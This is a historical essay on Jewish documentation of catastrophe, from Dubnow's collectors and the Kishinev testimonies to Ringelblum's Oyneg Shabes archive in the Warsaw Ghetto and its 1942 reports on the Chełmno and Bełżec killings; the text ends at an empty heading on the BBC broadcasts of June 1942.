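# Documenting and bearing witness when catastrophe seems certain

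## Bearing witness, and the record-keeping tradition before 1939

Bearing witness means stating or recording what one has seen of a wrong or disaster so that others can know it. Most people who do this expect to go on living afterwards, but in the ghettos and camps of German-occupied Europe, some did it expecting to die along with their whole community. The fullest case is Oyneg Shabes (Yiddish for "joy of the Sabbath"), the code name of a group that secretly documented the Warsaw Ghetto during the Second World War. The historian Samuel Kassow writes in *Documenting Catastrophe* that only three of its sixty or so members survived the war. Historians call the papers the group collected the Ringelblum Archive, after the group's founder, the historian Emanuel Ringelblum.

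Why would people in that position spend their last months keeping records? Philosophers, and more recently some researchers who study the dangers of AI, have asked a harder version of this question, about disasters that might leave no one to read the records. The Warsaw case comes first because the people involved left so much evidence of what they thought they were doing.

### Four uses of a record

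A record can warn people who still have time to act, but only if it quickly reaches someone with the power to help. A record sealed in a box under a cellar floor can't serve as a warning while it stays hidden.

It can also serve as evidence in court. Judges want names, dates, signed statements and, where possible, the perpetrators' own papers. People who gather evidence for this purpose assume that a court will one day hear it.

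People also make records for posterity, meaning later readers who may or may not exist or find them. Nobody can know what those readers will ask, so such a record should be broad. It also has to survive damp, fire and the death of everyone who knows where it is.

Lastly, making a record can change its maker's last months. It gives a person work, colleagues and a reason to look closely at what is happening, even if no page survives.

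One document may serve several of these purposes. Gustawa Jarecka, a writer in the Warsaw Ghetto, finished only the introduction to a report on the deportations of 1942 before the Germans deported her and her two children. Kassow finds in it a wish to bring the killers to justice, a hope that later historians would use the victims' words to change the world, and an assertion of individuality on the brink of death. But the purposes can conflict. Warning people requires publicity, which conflicts with the secrecy needed to hide papers for posterity. A diary can console its writer without being accurate, so it may be poor evidence.

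Jewish historians disagreed about whether later generations would believe such a record. In the summer of 1943, in the Majdanek camp, the historian Yitzhak Schiper told a fellow prisoner that "everything depends on who transmits our testament to future generations", because victors usually write history. But he feared that nobody would want to believe a Jewish account. Kassow writes that Ringelblum, Schiper's former student, did not doubt that the world would believe one if it had the proper evidence. That confidence explains much of the Warsaw archive's character. If belief depends on evidence, it is worth taking risks to gather a large and varied collection in which independent sources corroborate each other.

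### From Dubnow's appeal to the Kishinev notebooks

Ringelblum's documentation project had precedents. The historian Laura Jockusch argued in *Chronicles of catastrophe* (2008) that East European Jews had been responding to major antisemitic violence with documentation committees since the start of the twentieth century.

Collecting began even earlier, as an effort to recover the past. In October 1891 Simon Dubnow, a self-taught historian in the Russian Empire, published an essay that called on Jews to gather the sources of their own history. In a passage reprinted in the Posen Library's *Let Us Seek and Investigate*, he regretted that his forefathers, who worked so hard on religion and law, had not spent "even an eighth of one-eighth" of that effort on recording the events they witnessed. A Hebrew version followed in 1892, and free copies went out across the Pale of Settlement, the western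 region where the empire confined most of its Jews. Between 1893 and 1895 Dubnow's readers sent him hundreds of documents, according to the Empire Archival Discovery Cooperative's guide to his papers: minute books of Jewish communities, letters, legends, inscriptions and texts about martyrs.

Dubnow added the volunteer collector, in Yiddish the *zamler*. Jews had no state to keep an archive, so the work fell to whoever in a given town could copy out an old register. Jockusch, in *Historiography in Transit*, describes the underlying idea that writing history was a collective, national task, and that knowledge of the past would hold Jews together as religion once had. Dubnow was not the only source of this thinking. Sources' *Home and History*, a review of Natalia Aleksiun's collective biography of Polish Jewish historians, objects to the usual account in which Jewish history-writing passes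 straight from Prussia to Russia and skips Austrian Galicia, where Ringelblum came from.

Dubnow's collectors were working on earlier centuries. In 1903 a commission of inquiry headed by Dubnow applied the method to an event only weeks old, the pogrom at Kishinev, in the empire's Bessarabian province. Rioters had killed 49 people, wounded 586 and destroyed more than 1,500 Jewish homes there at Easter, according to figures reproduced by JewishGen. The commission sent the thirty-year-old Hebrew poet Chaim Nachman Bialik from Odessa to interview the survivors. Bialik spent over a month in Kishinev and filled four notebooks. Dubnow wanted evidence in case the murderers ever came to trial, according to the popular history site Unpacked.

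Kishinev added the practice of interviewing victims soon after the violence, and the use of records as legal evidence. It also exposed a weakness of interviews. The Kishinev community had asked Bialik to help survey property damage while he took testimony. *In the City of Slaughter: The Hidden Voice of the Pogrom Victims*, a scholarly article on the interviews, suggests that witnesses may therefore have believed their compensation depended on cooperating with him. A careful reader has to allow for this possibility, though it does not make the testimony false.

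The interviews had their greatest effect through Bialik's poem "In the City of Slaughter". JTA's *The Lingering Impact of the Kishinev Pogrom* recounts that Bialik came away ashamed that the Jews had not defended themselves and said so in the poem, which stirred many people, including Vladimir Jabotinsky, later a Zionist leader. The bibliography in ibiblio's *Jews in Russia* lists a Russian version of the poem from 1906 and an edition of the testimonies from 1991. The testimonies differ from the poem, which gives Bialik's judgment of the victims but not their response to it. According to the article on the interviews, the survivors' accounts challenge the assumption that they had known what was coming, and describe profound disorientation.

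### War and civil war, 1915 to 1921

On 1 January 1915, five months into the First World War, the Yiddish writers I. L. Peretz, Yankev Dinezon and S. An-sky published an appeal in a Warsaw newspaper asking ordinary readers to record what was happening to them. "We must become the historians of our part," they wrote, or else "total strangers" would write in the Jews' name. The translation comes from *Beyond Research*, Alyssa Quint's review of An-sky's war chronicle in The Forward. According to Quint, the three were convinced that worse lay ahead. Dubnow had asked people to send in the papers of the dead, and Bialik had questioned survivors after the event, but the 1915 appeal asked people to write about themselves and to start before the disaster was over.

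An-sky, who had led an expedition in 1912 to collect folktales, songs and photographs in Jewish Ukraine, went to the front with a medical unit of the Russian army, carrying a briefcase of cash from the Jews of St Petersburg. In each town he looked for surviving Jews who would distribute the money and report the atrocities to him. The same people thus handled both relief and documentation, an arrangement later repeated on a much larger scale in Warsaw. According to Zavadivker's *On Writing Catastrophe*, the Russian military deported nearly half a million Jews and carried out hundreds of pogroms during the war. An-sky's chronicle records that nine Jews were hanged at Radom for "welcoming Germans", seven at Zamość on the same charge, and four at Kraśnik, including two rabbis. In her dissertation, *Blood and Ink*, Zavadivker concludes that he and the writers who followed him had established a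 Russian Jewish way of writing about war before the Holocaust.

The civil war after the Russian Revolution brought massacres on a larger scale to Ukraine, and the effort to document them produced the most systematic archive so far. According to the Center for Jewish History's *A Holocaust Before The Holocaust*, the historian Elias Tcherikower and several colleagues founded an Editorial Board in May 1919 to collect and investigate material on the pogroms. They began while the killing was still going on, travelling from town to town to gather testimonies, photographs and lists of victims. For the worst pogroms, the Board and other bodies independently collected material on the same events, so later readers could check one set against another. In 1921 Tcherikower helped found an archive in Berlin to preserve and publish the material.

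Some of this material reached a courtroom. In 1926 Shalom Schwarzbard, a watchmaker in Paris, shot dead Symon Petliura, the exiled Ukrainian leader whom he held responsible for the pogroms. Tcherikower testified for the defence and brought the Board's documentation with him. The jury acquitted Schwarzbard in 1927. The record had worked as evidence, but in the trial of a man who avenged the victims rather than of the men who carried out the massacres.

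The survival of these papers owed much to chance. Dubnow, who left Berlin when Hitler came to power in 1933, gave most of his own archive to YIVO, the institute for research on East European Jewish life in Vilna. Tcherikower was supposed to send it on but delayed, and had to move it to Paris in a hurry. It was hidden in southern France during the war and arrived intact in New York in 1944. Dubnow took the smaller part with him to Riga. The Germans confiscated it when they arrested him, and a Gestapo officer killed him in December 1941. About three linear feet of the Riga papers came back after the war.

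### YIVO and its collectors

YIVO was founded in Berlin in 1925 and based in Vilna, which was then in Poland. Tcherikower chaired its Historical Section until 1940 (Sklar, 2021, *Featured Artifact*), so the organiser of the pogrom archive helped to run the institute that trained the next generation.

YIVO took over Dubnow's volunteers and gave them better research methods. Its researchers studied Jewish society past and present through interviews, questionnaires, statistics and autobiographical essays, and in the 1930s it held contests that invited young people to write their life stories. The questionnaires were important because they let untrained people in different towns produce answers that a historian could compare. The contests brought in people who would never have thought scholars would study their lives.

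Collecting also had a political purpose. Jewish scholars who had to rely on state papers depended on officials who were often hostile, and collecting was a way out of that dependence. The motto of Ringelblum's circle was "history for the people and by the people". In *The YIVO Origins of the Oyneg Shabes Archive*, the announcement of a lecture for October 2026, Kassow states that no institution did more than YIVO to shape the ethos of the Warsaw archive. He names six of the archive's key members who had been YIVO activists, including Ringelblum.

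None of these record-keepers, however, had tried to document a catastrophe from inside a sealed district. Bialik came to Kishinev from outside and went home afterwards, An-sky held the formal rank of a Russian officer, and Tcherikower got his papers to Berlin. All of them also worked for a Jewish public that would still be there to read the results.

### Emanuel Ringelblum before the war

Ringelblum was born in 1900 in Buczacz, a Galician town then in Austria-Hungary, and fled west with his family in 1914 ahead of the Russian army. As a teenager he joined Poalei Tsiyon, a party that combined Marxism with Zionism, and when it split in 1920 he joined the pro-Soviet left wing, which championed Yiddish. The party taught him to look at economic life and the poor. He enrolled in history at Warsaw University in 1919 and received his doctorate in 1927. By 1939 he had published 126 scholarly articles,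 according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Emanuel Ringelblum and the Creation of the Oneg Shabbat Archive*.

Ringelblum's subjects included people whom earlier historians had passed over. Writing about obscure eighteenth-century Warsaw jesters, he added, "let us mention their names so that they will be remembered". In 1923 he and his friend Raphael Mahler founded a Young Historians Circle, which met monthly until 1939 and took a leading part in YIVO's Historical Section. When radicals in his party called for a boycott of YIVO as "bourgeois science", he refused to join it. Kassow acknowledges that Ringelblum brought his politics into his historical work. His dislike of the Jewish middle class and of rival socialists shows in his wartime writing too.

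Meir Korzen, a former member of the Circle, recalled in 1955 that colleagues had known Ringelblum more as an organiser than as an original thinker. Kassow partly accepts this but sees it as a strength. Jewish historians in Poland had no university or government support and needed someone who could organise, and Kassow thinks the more famous scholars of the day, including Schiper, would not have built a collective archive.

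He learned much of that skill in relief work. From 1930 he worked for the American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee, an aid organisation that supported almost nine hundred free-loan societies in Poland and expected local communities eventually to provide half the capital. Ringelblum valued this approach because it differed from charity. In October 1938 Germany expelled some 17,000 Polish Jews, and about 6,000 of them were stranded, cold and hungry, in the border town of Zbąszyń. In his five weeks there, Ringelblum set up a welfare office, a legal section and a migration department, arranged cultural activities, and kept notes on the refugees.

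When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, he had just come back from a Zionist congress in Geneva. Many Jewish leaders fled Warsaw. His brother-in-law begged him to go too, but he answered that somebody had to stay to organise relief. He became a leader of the Aleynhilf, the Jewish self-help organisation that ran soup kitchens and aided refugees in the city, and later provided cover for the archive.

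### The Warsaw Ghetto, 1940 to 1943

The Germans sealed the ghetto in November 1940, shutting several hundred thousand people into one district of the city. Refugees from other towns crowded into centres where typhus spread. Many people starved. By May 1942 Ringelblum was asking in his diary whether the Aleynhilf should go on dividing its food equally, and so perhaps save no one, or keep a chosen few alive.

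The Great Deportation began in July 1942. By September the Germans had sent more than 300,000 people to the Treblinka death camp, leaving a much smaller ghetto organised around German-run workshops. Support for armed resistance grew among those still inside. When German forces came to clear the ghetto in April 1943, the Jewish Fighting Organisation, commanded by Mordecai Anielewicz, and other groups fought back. Anielewicz died in May, and the Germans reduced the district to rubble.

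## 1939 to 1941: an archive of ghetto life for readers after the war

### From one man's notes to an organised group

Ringelblum started the archive alone, within weeks of the invasion. In *Oneg Shabbat* (printed in 1968), which he wrote about three and a half years into the war, he dates the archive's foundations to October 1939. The title is the Hebrew form of the group's Yiddish name. His work at the Aleynhilf brought him daily news of what was happening to Jews in and around Warsaw, and he wrote it down.

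Accounts differ on when the notes became a group project. The National WWII Museum's *Emanuel Ringelblum and the Oyneg Shabes Archive* dates the first Saturday meetings to October 1939 and describes a secretary at work by May 1940. Kassow dates the formal group to November 1940, when the ghetto closed. Both may be right, since friends could have met and passed on news for a year before anyone gave them tasks. Ringelblum's own words for 1939 are "I began to collect", which suggest a private chronicle.

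Ringelblum recruited people he already knew or met through relief work. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Oneg Shabbat Archive*, he met newcomers to the city through the Aleynhilf, such as Rabbi Shimon Huberband, from Piotrków. He also recruited trusted friends from YIVO and the Joint Distribution Committee, his prewar employer, among them the journalist Rachel Auerbach and the teacher Abraham Lewin. Kassow counts among the recruits religious Jews, Communists, Zionists and members of the Bund, the Jewish socialist party that Ringelblum's own party had fought for years. The Institute of National Remembrance's *Animated by one spirit imbued with one idea* quotes Ringelblum's description of the group as "a fraternal union in which everyone helps each other", but Kassow writes that party differences never entirely disappeared.

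### Meetings, secretaries and secrecy

An executive committee ran the group and met on Saturday afternoons. It raised money, chose research topics and decided whom to recruit. It oversaw writers, some of whom contributed one essay while others wrote constantly, and interviewers, who went out to collect information. The interviewers ran the greatest daily risk because they found many of their informants in refugee centres full of typhus.

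Two secretaries coordinated this work: Hersh Wasser, an economist from the left wing of Poalei Tsiyon, and Eliyahu Gutkowski, a teacher from the rival right wing. With Ringelblum, they followed each project and made sure that writers finished what they had promised. According to the Jewish Historical Institute in Warsaw, Wasser also obtained and catalogued documents, kept the list of workers, bought the stationery and managed the money. Both men helped to produce underground newspapers and passed information from the archive to them, so some of what the group learned reached readers in the ghetto immediately, though those readers did not know its source.

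The finished papers went to a separate "technical staff" under Israel Lichtenstein, a schoolteacher. Only his team held the documents. Within the group, only they, Ringelblum and a few others knew where the papers were, so a member captured by the Germans could betray colleagues but probably not the archive's location.

The Aleynhilf gave the group good cover. The Germans tolerated it, partly because of its link with an American aid organisation, and its staff had obvious reasons to ask people questions. An interview with a refugee, a survey in a soup kitchen or an essay contest for young people could all pass as welfare work. The directors of kitchens and schools could tell the group about people worth interviewing. The group met in the Main Judaic Library, next to the Great Synagogue, where the Aleynhilf had its office. According to the Jewish Historical Institute, people in the ghetto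 knew nothing of the archive.

That cover made the evidence harder to trust, because a refugee who thought she was talking to the organisation that fed her might have shaped her story to please it. Bialik's interviews at Kishinev raise the same doubt. The Gestapo never found the archive, but to keep it secret the group left out both Schiper and Meyer Balaban, another famous Jewish historian, and turned down some documents.

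The group also kept its distance from the Judenrat, the Jewish council through which the Germans administered the ghetto. Ringelblum and his colleagues regarded the council as corrupt and believed that they and the Aleynhilf spoke for the real community. Kassow thinks this belief influenced what they collected until the summer of 1942. He also points out that they had more freedom in Warsaw than they would have had in other large ghettos. The Warsaw ghetto was less isolated than the one in Łódź, and its economy was less regimented. It also had more than a thousand house committees, which Ringelblum had helped to organise and which connected the Aleynhilf with ordinary tenants.

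### Who was paid, and from what money

The Aleynhilf absorbed most of the archive's running costs into its own budget and paid most of the archive's staff as welfare workers. Some ran departments. Mémorial de la Shoah's *The Oyneg Shabbes collective* names Huberband, the economist Menakhem Linder and Lichtenstein as the heads of the Aleynhilf's religious, statistical and educational sections. A few contributors may have received money from the archive directly. *The Ringelblum Archive*, the Jewish Historical Institute's edition of the documents, describes notes by Wasser from June 1942 as "perhaps" a list of payments to associates.

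The official ration in the ghetto fell below 200 calories a day, by the National WWII Museum's figures, so a job of any kind mattered a great deal. Ringelblum and others used the Aleynhilf to create jobs for teachers, writers and scholars who might otherwise have starved. Nobody risked arrest by the Gestapo for the wage alone, but some contributors to the archive must have taken assignments partly in order to eat, as well as out of duty to posterity.

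It also put them in an uncomfortable position. Kassow writes that starving people often saw men like Ringelblum as arbiters of life and death, who controlled access to food and work and looked after their friends. Members of the group knew this, and some, including Auerbach, wrote about it.

### The book on two and a half years of war

At first the group only collected material. In 1941 it took on a more ambitious project, a study of Jewish life under the occupation titled "Two and a Half Years". The period, counted from September 1939, would have ended in about March 1942. The planners wanted a book of 1,600 pages. A partial outline lists eighty-one headings, including women, children, corruption, religious life, prices, soup kitchens, relations with Poles and with Germans, the Jewish police, and "opinions about the future of the Jewish people".

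Each topic had a leader, and some people led several. They worked from outlines and questionnaires, as YIVO did. An interviewer took notes and later wrote them up as a fuller report, which was filed with original documents or described copies. Ringelblum insisted on hearing from different kinds of people on each subject, such as religious and secular people, or young and old.

The group planned to give economics a large place in its work. It wanted to know what the ghetto exported, its balance of trade, and the rate at which people exchanged złotys for dollars. Ringelblum thought this part had only limited success. Kassow disagrees, chiefly because of the economist Jerzy Winkler's study of trade across the wall.

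The group planned to document life well beyond Warsaw. Refugees had come from hundreds of towns, and the group used their accounts to assemble about 400 essays on what had happened in each place. Ringelblum considered these essays the most valuable material in the archive. In a passage from early 1943, reprinted by the Jewish Historical Institute, he wondered how their writers could describe such events so calmly, and called their tone "a calm of a cemetery". Couriers brought other news. Many were women whose looks let them pass as non-Jewish Poles.

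### One study from outline to file: Cecylia Słapakowa on women

Cecylia Słapakowa (some historians write Cecilia Slepak), who wrote the study of women, came from a Russian-speaking Jewish family in Vilna. According to Majchrowska's *The winners of life. Cecylia Słapakowa*, Słapakowa reviewed for a Polish-language Jewish daily, worked with YIVO's Warsaw branch and translated Dubnow's history of the Jews into Polish. Early in the occupation she kept inviting writers and musicians to tea in her flat, to hold off fear and depression, until she had to move to the ghetto.

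Ringelblum commissioned the research in 1941. His handwritten outline for a study of "a Jewish woman" survives from some time after 28 August of that year. According to Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial institute, the aim was to understand how women had changed from the start of the war through the successive stages of the ghetto. Słapakowa chose women of different classes, education and occupation, including some who worked only at home. Between December 1941 and June 1942, she interviewed them about their lives before the war, the siege of Warsaw, and how they were managing.

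Majchrowska counts seventeen interviews, while the historian Dalia Ofer counts sixteen in *Her view through my lens* (2003). The women included a corset-maker who had turned to smuggling but given it up as too dangerous, a philologist who knew four languages and worked in a box factory, a nurse who ran a kitchen for orphans, a refugee and a cleaner. Almost all appear under an initial. Historians can identify only Basia Temkin-Berman, a librarian who set up a children's library in the ghetto. She is also the only one known to have survived.

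An interviewer's notes could be very bare. *The Ringelblum Archive* includes a numbered record of an unnamed interviewer's conversation with a Mrs H. about the bombing of 1939. The interviewer calls her "the informant" and notes where she was, how many bombs hit the building, the number of casualties next door and who was sheltering with her. Słapakowa's finished texts are closer to short biographies. The account of Mrs D. follows her through an overcrowded centre where theft and denunciation were common and the family lived on two plates of soup a day from a public kitchen, until her luck changed in April 1940. Słapakowa also describes Mrs D. silently scrubbing the top of a cupboard, then suddenly turning to her employer and shouting that she wanted so much to live through this.

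The longest extract in English concerns "Mrs. G.", or Guta, and comes from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *A Jewish Woman in Warsaw from September 1939 to the Present*. The manuscript is unsigned, but Ofer argues that Słapakowa wrote it, and the museum accepts this as likely. Guta married at the outbreak of the war, and her husband left her two days later. She kept her parents and brother alive by waitressing, smuggling and, increasingly, sex work. The account explains how each worked. As a waitress she earned ten per cent of the takings, but most of her income came from tips. To smuggle goods, she waited from midnight in the entrance of her building, beside the ghetto wall, until a shoemaker on the other side whistled, then ran out to collect them. A lover in the intelligence branch of the Polish police got her a flat and could free prisoners from one jail, though not from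 another.

Słapakowa, if she was the author, took down what Guta told her and also quoted the building's watchman, the neighbours and a friend of the shoemaker. Guta's mother defended her daughter, saying, "If not for Guta, we'd be lying on Gęsia long ago." The Jewish cemetery was on Gęsia Street. After one remark by Guta about happiness, Słapakowa added "(exactly)" to show that the words were Guta's own.

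Słapakowa's account also shows disapproval. The historian Katarzyna Person, quoted by Majchrowska, praises her for writing with empathy and not judging the women. That praise is hard to reconcile with the pages on Guta, where Słapakowa writes of a "moral quagmire" and of Guta's "distasteful courage" in no longer hiding the affair. The Jewish Women's Archive's *Cecila Slepak* is more accurate in noting that the author's own biases come through. Readers can still reach a kinder verdict than hers from the facts she records.

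Słapakowa probably gave her notebooks to Gutkowski or Wasser before the deportations began in July 1942. The group tried to make two or three handwritten copies of every document. In lists he drew up in June and July 1942, Wasser marked only one copy of each text, often the duplicate. The Jewish Historical Institute infers that he meant to pull out one complete set and hide it elsewhere in the ghetto or smuggle it out. This did not happen, and nobody now knows why.

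### Menus, sweet wrappers and doorbell codes

The group also kept printed and handwritten scraps that most archives would have thrown away. The files hold sweet wrappers, tram tickets, ration cards, theatre posters and lecture invitations. Someone copied out the doorbell codes visitors used to ring for one family in a flat with dozens of tenants. The files also hold menus from ghetto cabarets offering roast goose and fine wines, hundreds of postcards from Jews in the provinces who were about to leave for an "unknown destination", and poems, plays, songs, drawings and watercolours.

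The archive also included children's writing. In one essay, on "What has changed for us during the war", a cobbler's child describes summer camps, a father who worked all day to feed the family, and a place in secondary school that the war took away. The Jewish Historical Institute quotes Ringelblum's remark that in this war "every Jew is a separate, individual world", which helps to explain why he wanted such writing as well as reports by experts.

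Ringelblum had two reasons for collecting so widely. He told Wasser that nobody in the ghetto could tell what later historians would consider important, so the historians should choose. The other reason was that people's memories changed as conditions worsened. By December 1939 they already looked back on the hard years before the war as a picnic. A year later they were behind a wall, and ordinary prewar life seemed wonderful and hardly worth writing about. Ringelblum therefore wanted people to write at once, and he added that a writer who waited until tomorrow might not be alive.

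The scraps are useful partly because nobody made them as testimony. A doorbell code had to be right to work, whereas a witness may exaggerate how crowded a building was. A menu with roast goose, filed near a ration card, is more convincing evidence of inequality in the ghetto than a complaint about the rich would be. Kassow makes a similar point about the essays, such as the journalist Peretz Opoczynski's sketches of house committees and the ghetto post office. Kassow doubts that any survivor would have written them after the war, when knowledge of the killing would have made such subjects seem trivial.

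### Objectivity, including about Jews

Ringelblum named comprehensiveness as the group's main principle and objectivity as its second. "We were trying to tell the whole truth, no matter how bitter," he wrote. The group's written outlines and spoken instructions called for objectivity even about the Germans, and the Jewish Historical Institute finds it in the texts. Some describe gendarmes who murdered children for smuggling food, while others describe gendarmes who helped child smugglers and treated them better than the Jewish or Polish police did. Refugees from Germany remembered some of their old neighbours as rather kind.

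Writers were just as frank about their own community. Essays on the Jewish police, whom the ghetto hated, confirm the rumours of favouritism and bribery in admission to the force, but also aim to show the full complexity of the subject. Smuggling is described both as a racket and as a way of keeping people fed, and it also interested Ringelblum as a case of Poles and Jews working together. According to Kassow, there is little sign that Ringelblum censored anything, and the files contain much criticism of the Aleynhilf, the organisation he helped to lead and passionately supported.

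The archive was open to bias from both its contributors and Ringelblum himself. One contributor, Różycki, warned readers that his reports from the street might seem one-sided: "Dark colours only. Nothing positive, lofty, or noble." He defended them by saying that he knew the street well. Kassow judges that Ringelblum was not entirely fair to Adam Czerniaków, the head of the Judenrat, and that he wanted the big study to discredit the Jewish middle class and expose leaders who had failed. Ringelblum's rule about multiple viewpoints gave some protection against this, because readers could compare his account with other people's.

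The harshness also had a legal purpose, because Ringelblum wanted the archive to serve a tribunal that would try "the Jewish, Polish, and German perpetrators" after the war. The literary historian David Roskies has observed that no later writing about the Warsaw Ghetto is as brutal as these accounts from the archive.

### What the members expected

Most historians think the archive began as a working collection for people who would survive the war, rather than as a farewell. German History Intersections' *Ringelblum Archive (1939–1943)* describes it as the intended basis for a history of Jews under occupation. Kassow goes further, inferring that Ringelblum wanted the big study to give postwar Polish Jews a "usable past", from which they would learn to value Yiddish, take pride in their culture and see how resourceful ordinary people had been. He presents this as a reasonable inference and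 has no plain statement of it from Ringelblum.

The most quotable evidence is weaker than it looks. Wasser, one of the three members who survived, later reported that Ringelblum had told him, "Collect as much as possible. They can sort it out after the war." Ringelblum's own longer explanation of the archive dates from after the Great Deportation. Judging by its past tense, so does the claim in Posen Library's *Oyneg Shabes Archive* that everyone involved understood the need to leave future generations a record of "the tragedy of Polish Jewry". Someone writing in 1943 could easily have assumed that the archive's purpose that year had also been its purpose in 1940.

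The group's plans from before 1942 are better evidence, because nobody could revise them afterwards. It asked for a study of the złoty's exchange rate and for opinions on the future of the Jewish people, which people preparing a farewell don't usually do. A tribunal for Jewish offenders makes sense only if some of them, and a community that wants them tried, survive the war. The use of initials also fits this reading. Ringelblum had once taken care to name forgotten jesters, but Guta, a young woman with a life to resume, had good reason to want her name left out. The initials would also have protected her if the Germans had seized the papers, so they are weaker evidence than the rest.

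The women also spoke of life after the war. A Mrs F. told Słapakowa, "After the war, I will make up for my losses." Some of the women described in the archive decided to have children in the ghetto. Słapakowa wrote of the Jewish woman that "she wants to build foundations for future social and economic rebirth". Majchrowska, following Kassow, suggests that Słapakowa hoped her research would make people rethink social attitudes after the war.

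The members did not think they were safe. By July 1942, before the deportations to Treblinka began, some 92,000 people had died in the ghetto, nearly a fifth of its population. In November 1941, while the big study was under way, Ringelblum wrote of hearing a child of three or four crying in the street in the evening, and expected that someone would find the body in the morning. Any contributor might die of typhus or hunger, so the members made copies and worked in secret to guard against losing both people and papers. They still assumed that Polish Jewry would outlive the war, even if they themselves did not. It is therefore accurate to say that they were writing for survivors, as long as this means the community and not that each writer expected to survive.

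That assumption survived the first reports of mass murder, which reached Warsaw at the beginning of 1942. Kassow writes that even Ringelblum refused for a long time to believe the worst. Słapakowa kept interviewing people until June. The account of Guta ends that summer, after her brother was seized in a street round-up and sent off by train. Her lover in the police was still trying to find out the address.

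## 1942 to 1944: warning the world, then burying the archive

Mémorial de la Shoah's *Alerting the world* recounts that from October 1941, refugees brought news to Warsaw of massacres behind the Russian front. People in the ghetto could still hope that this killing was part of the fighting in the east. Members of Oyneg Shabes lost that hope when they received an account from western Poland, which Germany had annexed in 1939 and where there had been no front for more than two years.

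### Szlama Ber Winer's escape from Chełmno

Szlama Ber Winer was born in 1911 in Izbica Kujawska, a small town in the annexed region. The Germans took him to the village of Chełmno on 5 January 1942, according to Majchrowska's *This is probably the last letter I'm writing to you*. Four weeks earlier they had opened a death camp there, their first at a fixed site. Guards told the people who arrived to undress, then rushed them into vans. Each van's exhaust pipe fed back into the closed compartment, and everyone inside suffocated within 15 to 20 minutes. The bodies went into graves in a forest clearing a few kilometres away.

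Winer lived because the guards put him in the squad that dug the graves. According to Ynet's *How Jewish escapees first exposed Nazi death camps*, he described how the guards forced prisoners to pull gold teeth from the dead. One day at lunch he learned that his parents and brother had already been buried. Back at work he tried to get close enough to see them. One guard hit him with a lump of frozen soil and another fired at him. He said none of his roughly sixty relatives was still alive.

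The gravediggers soon realised that the Germans would kill them too. On 19 January Winer got out through a small window of the truck carrying him. He later said he escaped to save his own life and to let the world know about Chełmno.

He reached the town of Grabów the same day and told the rabbi, Yaakov Zilman, what he had seen. Zilman began writing to people he knew in other towns, including Warsaw and Łódź. One letter urged that "what has until now been kept in silence must be made public". Within days of the escape, the people passing on the news already expected others to disbelieve it. Another letter, which the Jewish Virtual Library prints with extracts from Winer's account, includes the plea "Do not think that a madman is writing".

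Winer went on to the Warsaw Ghetto, where the archive's secretary, Hersh Wasser, and his wife Bluma helped him. Majchrowska writes that the couple took down his testimony in February 1942. According to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team's *Chelmno Diary*, Winer wrote it himself at Ringelblum's urging. He appears in the papers under a false name, Jakub Grojnowski, so the document has circulated as the "Grojanowski Report". Some historians call him Szlamek Bajler.

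The group feared that the police would find Winer in Warsaw and sent him to a relative in Zamość, in the Lublin region. In early April he wrote to Wasser that the same thing was happening there, using guarded language about a family that had found itself "at the cemetery". "The cemetery is located in Bełżec," he added. "It is the same death as in Chełmno." He thought this was probably his last letter. About 11 or 12 April the Germans deported him to the Bełżec death camp, and on 24 April his nephew wrote to tell the Wassers that he was dead.

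### How the report reached London

The group wrote a report in Polish called "Events in Chełmno", based on testimony from Winer and another witness, Uszer Taube, and on other evidence. Majchrowska dates it to 25 March 1942, which is probably at least two days too late. According to the Jewish Historical Institute's edition of the archive, Henryk Woliński, an official in the Home Army (the main Polish resistance force), certainly had it by 23 March. The date of 25 March belongs to a separate report on the killings that Antoni Szymanowski wrote for the Home Army's information bureau. He drew on the group's report, Winer's testimony and Polish sources, so the material had passed quickly from the ghetto to the Polish underground.

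Szymanowski's report did not leave for London, where the Polish government-in-exile sat, until 23 June, and the Jewish Historical Institute's editors say nobody knows why. The Mémorial de la Shoah says the first report reached London in April, but this is hard to reconcile with the documents the editors trace.

Another route was faster. On 11 May the Bund activist Leon Feiner wrote a letter to London about the killings on behalf of the party's underground leaders. Sven Norrman, who represented a Swedish company in Warsaw, carried it out of the country, and it arrived around the beginning of June. The letter, which drew partly on "Events in Chełmno", went through the murders town by town and month by month, described the gas vans and estimated that the Germans had killed 700,000 Polish Jews. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews in Nazi-Occupied Countries*, the true figure was much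 higher. Feiner also wrote that no Jews in Europe would survive the war without substantial action to stop the murders.

The group wrote several texts for different readers. The archive holds five versions of the Chełmno report, because Wasser kept updating the estimates of the dead, and one in German whose intended reader remains unknown. One version has an introduction, written as a letter, that asks a person of Polish origin to spread the news.

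### A news service inside the ghetto

Winer's account led the group to drop its plan for a broad study of Jewish life under occupation. Instead, it began to document the destruction of one community after another and pass the news on, as the Jewish Historical Institute describes. Ringelblum, Gutkowski and Wasser set up what amounted to a press agency. Between late March and July 1942 they issued bulletins for the underground press, fifteen of which survive. Majchrowska describes them in *March 1942. First Oneg Shabbat bulletins*. Most entries briefly gave a place, an approximate date and a number of victims. The first bulletin, dated 27 March, already reported deportations to Bełżec. The 24 June bulletin reported another killing site, at Sobibór, 36 kilometres from Chełm.

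The first two bulletins came out in both Yiddish and Polish, the next six in Yiddish and the last seven in Polish. The switch to Polish suggests that by summer the editors were writing mainly for the Polish underground and, through it, for the outside world. Jewish readers still saw the news, because the papers of the two main Zionist youth movements, Dror and Hashomer Hatzair, often reprinted it word for word.

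In April the group wrote a second report, "The Second Stage", while the Germans were still deporting Lublin's Jews. It connected the 1941 massacres in the east, the disappearances in the west and the Lublin deportation, and concluded that the Germans had begun to exterminate all Jews in the occupied territories. This conclusion mattered more than any of the figures, because someone who read only one bulletin could take the events in it for a local atrocity. A longer report, "Gehenna of Polish Jews under the German Occupation", followed in June.

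The group had collected menus and sweet wrappers in case a later historian wanted them, but a bulletin for readers who might still act needed facts within days. The surviving catalogues reflect this change. Wasser started listing the collection again in May and June, and the Jewish Historical Institute's editors think he did so at first more to help colleagues find material for the reports than to prepare the collection for hiding.

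People who were sending warnings abroad also continued to keep records for readers after the war. Several of the group's closest collaborators began private diaries at about the same time in the spring and early summer, and the Jewish Historical Institute's editors do not think this was a coincidence.

### The BBC broadcasts of June 1942

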